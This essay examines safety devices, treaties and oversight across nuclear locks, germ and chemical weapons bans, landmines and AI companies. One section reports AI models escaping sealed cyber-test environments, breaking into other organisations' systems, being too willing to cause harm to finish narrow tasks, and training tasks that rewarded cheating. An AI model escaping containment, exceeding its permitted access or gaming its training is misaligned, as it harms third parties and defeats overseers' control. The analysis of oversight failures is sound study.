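### Who wants the danger?

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes don't account for people who might try to defeat the device. That omission hardly matters for ozone. Refrigerator makers wanted cold food, and reactor operators wanted neutrons. The danger was a side effect that they would give up if somebody made that affordable. But a government that points missiles at a city wants the threat, so it has a reason to defeat any device that would remove it.

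When someone wants the dangerous capability, a device's success depends heavily on how difficult or expensive it is to get around. Denaturing allows something close to a controlled comparison, because the same scientists proposed it for both uranium and plutonium in the same year. To get around it with uranium, a bomb-maker needs an enrichment plant, which is expensive and which inspectors have some chance of finding. With plutonium, the bomb-maker needs only a better design or a willingness to accept a smaller explosion. Missile defence is even weaker, because getting around it can be much cheaper than building it.

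Even without an opponent, a substitute can fail to spread if it has to compete with equipment that people already own. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* made this argument about clean energy. If solar power costs 50 a unit, power from a new coal plant costs 80, and an existing plant needs only 30 to keep running, nobody would build the new plant, but the owner of the old one has no reason to close it. The essay also predicted that countries would fight over who got to sell the new technology. Solar power has since become very cheap, but the United States and Europe have put tariffs on Chinese panels, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still at record levels in 2025. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the continued use of CFCs by setting a date after which nobody could make new ones, but no comparable agreement covers coal.

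## Do safety devices work without sound organisations?

President Kennedy's warhead locks, which became known as permissive action links (PALs), only had to stay locked until the president wanted the weapons to work. Engineers could manage that fairly well, and the locks did not have to stay ahead of a rival's missiles or compete on price. But the armed forces had to install the locks and look after the codes, and at first they did not want the locks.

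### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work every time the president orders its use and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one goal often harms the other. A lock that requires a code stops a rogue officer from firing the weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer who hasn't received the code.

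Crews opened an early PAL by entering a four-digit number on a portable device that plugged into the weapon. Later models take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If a lock allowed three tries, a thief would have a 0.03% chance of guessing four digits and a three-in-a-trillion chance of guessing twelve. A thief would probably try to bypass the lock's wiring rather than guess the code. Designers therefore put later locks deep inside the weapon and made the weapon unusable if someone tampered with it. By 1964 the Livermore laboratory had shown that this could work, so the hardest of the four aims on Wiesner's list was now achievable.

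Around the end of 1960, the physicist Harold Agnew toured NATO bases with a team of inspectors. On one runway they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a plane loaded with American nuclear bombs. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

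The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected to the locks. They argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and cared more about readiness. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory had called the lock a "prescribed action link", and officials changed the first word to "permissive" partly to make it sound less restrictive.

The Chiefs' worry was reasonable. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer who later became a researcher at Princeton, describes secret American studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders (Blair 2014). A force of 1,000 missiles would lose the use of ten if codes failed to reach one in a hundred, but of all 1,000 if an attack destroyed the only headquarters that held the codes. Successive presidents secretly gave senior commanders authority to launch under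 certain conditions, which made it more likely that the weapons could always be used when needed but raised the risk of a launch that should never happen.

The armed forces accepted locks when they saw that locks would let them spread weapons more widely in a crisis and still control them. Installation was still slow. In 1974, when two NATO members (almost certainly Greece and Turkey) were fighting each other, the US defense secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons had no PALs. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

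### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order required locks only for weapons in NATO commands, so it did not cover Minuteman missiles in the United States. Instead, each Minuteman would accept a launch command only after receiving an "enable" signal from a panel in the underground launch centre. Blair claimed that until 1977 the code on this panel was 00000000, and that every crew knew it.

The military denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

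In his reply, Blair (2015) quoted the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition required crews to keep the panel's eight switches at zero "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 edition added a step for entering an unlock code that came with the launch order. Blair also quoted the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles. According to that history, SAC needed to remove the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

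Blair campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, but these Air Force documents strongly support his main point. Before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The denial could be literally true only if a panel setting of eight zeros is not considered a code. The popular version of the story exaggerates the danger, though, because a launch normally required two officers in each of two separate centres.

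SAC made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would have to work more often, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That would weaken the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. The new panel would prevent an unauthorised launch while one officer was asleep. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. The missiles got a real lock partly so that SAC could relax the two-man rule, so safety improved less than it would have if SAC had added the lock and kept the rule.

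Britain relied on procedure for much longer. The BBC reported in 2007 that until the Royal Air Force retired its nuclear bombs in 1998, it armed them by turning a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The government's scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended PALs in the 1960s, but the Royal Navy replied that it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. A British submarine crew can still fire its missiles without a code from London, though several crew members have to cooperate.

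A submarine that needs a code to fire is useless if the government that holds the code has been wiped out, so the Navy's answer is less complacent than it sounds. The United States also left its submarine missiles without PALs for decades, relying instead on keys and procedures that involved most of the crew. Nobody is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority in either country, so the record does not show which method is safer.

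### Backups that fail together

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They concluded that organisations can be extremely reliable when leaders put safety first, several people check the same thing, junior staff have authority to act, and everyone trains constantly and learns from mistakes. In one story from this research, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The crew diverted aircraft until they found the tool, and the next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

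The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that in some complicated systems, small faults will occasionally combine in ways nobody foresaw, and too fast for anyone to intervene. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the evidence to favour the optimists, because there had been no accidental nuclear war. Instead he found a long series of near misses, and safety systems had helped cause several of them.

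Sagan's argument is largely about redundancy, the use of backups. Suppose each of two checks misses a fault 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each check's failures have a shared cause that defeats the other as well, the chance of a double failure is about

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.0011,

or eleven times higher. People may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking, and their managers may take more risks because they trust the backup.

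In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force captain says today's Minuteman has "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That may be true of the equipment, but in 2014 the Air Force found 34 missile officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and it eventually decertified 92, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Two officers who have copied the same answers are less able to catch each other's mistakes.

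Sagan's most striking case is a crash near Thule, an American base in Greenland, on 21 January 1968. A radar at Thule watched for Soviet missiles. If commanders in the United States lost contact with it, they would need to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had broken, so Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. That day, cushions stowed near a heating vent caught fire. Six of the seven crew members bailed out and survived, and the plane hit the sea ice about 11 kilometres from the base. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

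The weapon designers deserve much of the credit for that. They had tried to make sure that an accidental blast at one point in the explosives would not set off a chain reaction. But if the bomber had hit the radar it was backing up, SAC would have lost contact with both at once. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, separate sensors would have reported it, and the three signals together would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. SAC had therefore created a new way for a false alarm to happen by using an armed bomber as the backup.

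Secrecy made this harder to notice. Denmark, which governs Greenland, publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory, so outsiders could not openly question the flights. Blair describes a similar problem with the early Minuteman. The Air Force publicly called the missile's safety perfect, while its 1962 crew manual warned that after one malfunction "a single error or additional malfunction could initiate a countdown sequence". The crew could prevent this for two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair writes, the only idea left was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile.

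Believers in high reliability can point out that the bombs did not explode at Thule and that the Air Force learned from the crash, ending its routine flights with nuclear weapons almost at once. But the Air Force learned slowly, since it had only reduced the flights two years earlier, after another B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain and scattered plutonium there.

Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion do not settle the argument either, because even if the chance of one had been 1% every year, there would have been a 45% chance (0.99 to the power of 80) of avoiding one throughout. Near misses are better evidence because there are more of them, but organisations have to record them honestly. The sailor's commander rewarded him for reporting his lost tool, while the missile officers' superiors treated perfect exam scores as the way to promotion.

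### Helping a rival lock its weapons

An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had an interest in locks on Soviet weapons as well as on its own. In December 1962 a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described PALs in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments need more than a shared interest in safety to give this kind of help, and that much depends on how complicated the technology is. A government can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech, but a modern lock is part of the weapon's design. Sharing one would require engineers from both countries to work closely together, and either side might learn too much about the other's warheads. Ding finds that such cooperation needs scientists who already know and trust each other.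 American and Russian weapons scientists built such relationships in the 1990s, but the United States and China did not, and Washington reportedly refused when China asked for help with locks.

Recipients can also distrust a safety device supplied by another country. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to help guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

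Some critics object to giving such help at all, because a safer weapon is easier to deploy. Suppose a lock cuts each weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use by three-quarters, and the owner then deploys five times as many weapons. The total risk rises by a quarter (0.25 × 5 = 1.25). The objection is serious when a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, since the separation already prevents much of the unauthorised use that a lock would prevent. It is much weaker for the Soviet Union in 1962, which was going to deploy thousands of weapons whether or not McNaughton gave his speech.

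The same question has come up with AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of PALs to argue that the United States may again want, in its own interest, to make a competitor safer. It warns, however, that help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to keep to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

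RAND also thinks that contact between experts now makes later cooperation easier, as Ding's work would suggest. Such contact has become less common in nuclear security. NTI reports that rivalry has derailed official cooperation between the two countries, although their experts met again near Beijing in July 2026.

### Test environments with a way out

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they had been testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and were supposed to run in sealed environments. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open.

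OpenAI was not the first to report its own incident. Hugging Face, the company whose systems the models had entered, announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic did find its own cases, but only after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of these dates:

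| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review its records and stopped all its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic had identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic told its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |

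Anthropic reported the incidents within a week of finding them, but nobody had noticed them for three months. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observes that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

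The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and neither company had properly checked that this was true, though either could have. It is unclear whether each assumed that the other had checked, but checks are commonly missed that way. The episode also fits the argument that safety is not a property of a model, since the same behaviour would have harmed nobody in a sealed environment.

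A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic examined in July. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

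Even the July review missed at least one case. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a much larger search brought the total to four. The same partner had built all four environments, so the cases were probably not independent mistakes.

Anthropic was already working hard on security when the first incident happened. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this as a response to the incidents, but by Anthropic's account it came first. The effort overlooked tests, especially those in other companies' environments. In a separate lapse, as with the Minuteman panel, a safeguard existed but was not doing its job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*,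 filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to leave a test, end the task and alert a person. Partners that test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to checking before every test that the environment is sealed, telling the model exactly what is off limits, and watching the test as it runs. OpenAI published a review of its incident by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic said it planned to commission one. These steps are voluntary, but an outside reviewer with full access to the records could correct a company's account of itself, which Congress could not easily do with the Air Force.

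Better procedures would not have prevented every case. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed both, and said its models had been too willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later simulation of one incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at "concerning rates".

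Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed to this behaviour. By the spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Automated monitors had already flagged some of the faulty tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

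## Do treaties and norms hold when compliance cannot be checked?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but a member that suspects another of cheating has no inspectors to send. Members depend on one another to disclose violations, much as outsiders learned that Anthropic's models had escaped from their tests only because the company searched its own records and published what it found.

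Governments accepted this weakness in 1972 partly because they saw little use for the weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, after advisers told him that germs were too unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons. A promise to give up weapons needs little checking if no government wants them, but the Soviet government did want germ weapons.

### The Soviet programme

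Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their weapons programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who emigrated in 1992, wrote that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

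In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The question took 15 years to settle, though inspectors might have settled it in weeks.

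The programme is also a reason to be cautious about relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI training run. If the 30,000 people involved had each decided independently whether to talk, someone would almost certainly have reported it. Yet the first senior scientist to describe Biopreparat to a Western government, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not defect until 1989.

Members can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto, and the United States never made a formal complaint. The only formal complaint so far came from Russia in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of doing weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia offered no convincing evidence, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

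In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme and agreed to visits by British and American experts. They saw some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Dodge reasonably uses the case to support her claim that hostile states break their promises. Still, the convention may have had some effect on other countries. Few are suspected of having had a large germ weapons programme since 1972, though many of the rest may never have wanted one.

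### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added some checks. By 2001 the draft would have required them to declare sites such as vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories, accept some visits, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies at risk.

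Both of his points had merit. A fermenter can grow a vaccine one week and anthrax the next, and its operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Inspectors who looked closely enough to detect such misuse would also learn more secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies. But the protocol didn't have to catch every small laboratory to be useful. A programme with 30,000 workers would have had to hide many large sites or explain them to inspectors.

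The United States also had research that would have been awkward to explain. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small plant that could produce germs. Officials said that this was defensive research, which the convention allows, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

### An AI that everyone can trust

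On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), from the disarmament website The Trench, notes that Washington had opposed verification for more than two decades, and that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and gave little detail. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged the convention's members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. So far they have not turned that opening into a working verification system. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing* still described the convention as facing "a defining test".

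An AI system could plausibly search scientific papers, trade records and reports of disease for signs of weapons work, but somebody would still have to visit the laboratories it flagged. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 laboratories are secretly making weapons, and that the system flags four of them along with 1% of the others. Only four of the roughly 104 flagged laboratories, or about 4%, would be making weapons. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would shorten the list to about 14, but the treaty's members have no right to visit those laboratories without an agreement like the one the United States rejected in 2001.

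### What chemical inspectors achieved

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 1997 they have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries had declared these stocks, and an American plant in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket, filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW says that while the destruction plants were running, its inspectors stayed on site, watched through closed-circuit cameras and examined records.

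No comparable process exists for biological weapons, but inspection only partly explains the difference between the two treaties. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the declared chemical weapons, and they had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to destroy most of them. Chemical weapons are also easier to count, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample.

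The inspectors could confirm only the destruction of stocks they knew about. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The following March someone used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The members' executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. After Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the attack but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

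A failed search would embarrass the accuser, and the accused state can keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. If proof of cheating is worth 10 to the accuser, an empty visit costs it 4, and *p* is the chance that the inspectors find proof, a request is worth making only when

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ 29%.

An accuser who is almost certain that weapons are present may still put *p* below 29% if the weapons could easily be moved within four days. The threat of an inspection might have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much from the fact that no member has requested one.

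### Syria's sarin

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand, in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. When President Obama threatened air strikes, Syria's ally Russia arranged a deal in which Syria joined the convention and gave up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of them. Destroying them took longer than planned, but NDTV reports that a US Navy ship neutralised most of the material and that a plant in Texas destroyed the last 75 cylinders. Gray's supporters can fairly count this as a success for threats. But bombing would have been a poor way to remove the weapons, and the OPCW gave both sides a way to do it that they accepted.

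Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members then gave the organisation itself the power to name attackers, and its investigators attributed several more attacks to Syrian forces. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and bombed other sites with Britain and France in 2018, but President Assad stayed in power.

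By 2018 a chemical attack in Syria was likely to be detected, since investigators could test blood from victims and soil from their towns. The penalties were the loss of Syria's vote at the OPCW and damage to some buildings, which mattered little to a government fighting for survival. The OPCW gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and it then had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

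### Is there a nuclear taboo?

No treaty that the nuclear powers have joined forbids them to use nuclear weapons in war, yet no country has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it doesn't easily explain why nuclear powers have also not used these weapons against countries that could not retaliate in kind. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm that made nuclear weapons seem unacceptable developed first among the public and then among officials.

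She bases this on records of American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 war against Iraq. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They wanted to be free to use the bomb like any other weapon, so their agreement is good evidence that they felt pressure from the taboo. By 1991 senior officials were ruling out nuclear weapons with hardly any debate.

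But there were also practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In 1966 scientists advising the Pentagon found that small nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam, because the enemy offered few concentrated targets. Colin Powell, the top American officer in 1991, ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces, which found that seriously damaging even one division in the desert would take a considerable number of weapons. An army's failure to use a weapon is weak evidence of a taboo if the weapon would not have been useful.

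In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used a survey experiment to separate the two explanations. They told Americans that a terrorist laboratory in Syria was building a nuclear bomb, and that the president could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, which would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success and the conventional one had 45%. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, a majority preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

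These results are strong evidence against an absolute taboo among the American public, but weaker evidence about presidents, who would have to live with the consequences and whose advisers would warn them about other countries' reactions. Survey respondents also accept the stated odds, whereas a president would doubt them. Still, Tannenwald's theory relies partly on public opinion, and the public may not restrain a president who decides that a nuclear strike would work.

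Breaches of the norm against nuclear use are also easier to detect than breaches of the ban on germ weapons. Everyone would know within hours if a country had destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, but a country could keep germ weapons in a freezer for decades without another government finding out. The long record of nuclear restraint is therefore poor evidence that a norm can prevent secret breaches.

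### Mines that switch themselves off

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel landmines, which stay dangerous long after a war is over and can harm children as well as soldiers. It has no standing inspectorate, so members report on themselves, and a network of campaign groups publishes an annual survey. Breaches are fairly easy to notice because mines injure people and deminers find them. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

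The United States never joined the mine ban treaty and instead developed mines that blow themselves up after a set time, usually hours or days. If the mechanism fails, the battery eventually runs down and the mine can no longer go off. This technological fix protects civilians without requiring armies to give up mines. A separate 1996 agreement allows scattered mines of this kind if no more than 10% remain unexploded after 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

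If an army scattered 100,000 mines that only just met this standard, up to 10,000 would still be on the ground after a month, and up to 100 would still work after four months. That is far better than 100,000 ordinary mines, but a farmer can't tell the 100 live mines from the 9,900 dead ones, so deminers have to treat all 10,000 as dangerous. The Pentagon claims much higher reliability than the standard requires, but after the 1991 war a contractor working in one sector of Kuwait reported finding nearly 2,000 American mines that had failed to self-destruct.

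The ban seems to have influenced the United States even though it never joined. American forces used hardly any anti-personnel mines after 1991. In November 2024, however, President Biden agreed to send some to Ukraine, a member of the ban that was at war with Russia, a non-member.

Russia's neighbours then began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were to follow in early 2026. The five exits were the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reduced the membership from 166 to 161. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributes the decision to Russia's war against Ukraine, which it says has profoundly changed security in Europe. Lithuania and Finland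 plan to make mines again, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025).

Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the withdrawals were meant more to show determination than to improve defences, and that the mines could harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. It may be right about the military value, but the governments evidently judged it differently once an invasion seemed possible. A weaker agreement that allowed self-disabling mines might not have kept them in, because a mine that lasts 15 days can slow an attack that has already started but can't guard a border for years.

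All five governments left legally, whereas the Soviet Union had stayed in the biological convention and cheated. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that members must give six months' notice and can't leave during an armed conflict. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. The norm against mines had lasted more than 25 years among countries that saw little need for them, but countries where the need seemed greatest abandoned it.

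### What AI companies have promised

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable AI if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Better monitoring would not have prevented this, since Anthropic changed the promise openly. The promise had required the company to hold back even if its rivals did not, which is the worst outcome for a player in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic could also release itself from the promise at any time.

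Companies and governments have since made other commitments, which differ widely in what they let outsiders check:

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety policy | The published text and the company's reports | Criticism |
| METR's place inside Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see | An unfavourable public report |
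| OpenAI's pilot assessments | Models, documents and staff within agreed limits | An unfavourable public report |
| White House accord | Whatever the company and its chosen auditor publish | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Documents and models that the European Commission demands | Fines and possible loss of the EU market |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this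 access, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

The comparison with banks is incomplete, because bank supervisors have a regulator's legal powers and banks don't choose them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the organisation that reviewed OpenAI's July incident. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less access, and those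 in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data, which it began before the new arrangement and published on 5 November, shows how this could work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, so it is good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome conclusions. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed so much detail that its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that others would find METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other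 developers go faster. Companies, like states, therefore face the transparency-security trade-off.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The other two groups are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

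Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and decides which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

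Outside evaluators face limits even when they have access. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and faced so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Companies also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and computing. Crowe's warning that watchdogs gradually come to serve those they watch therefore applies here too.

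### From a voluntary accord to law

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

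The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a standard test. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Still, the accord makes later evasion a little more embarrassing. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also allows that it might make sense to turn the steps into law.

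The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

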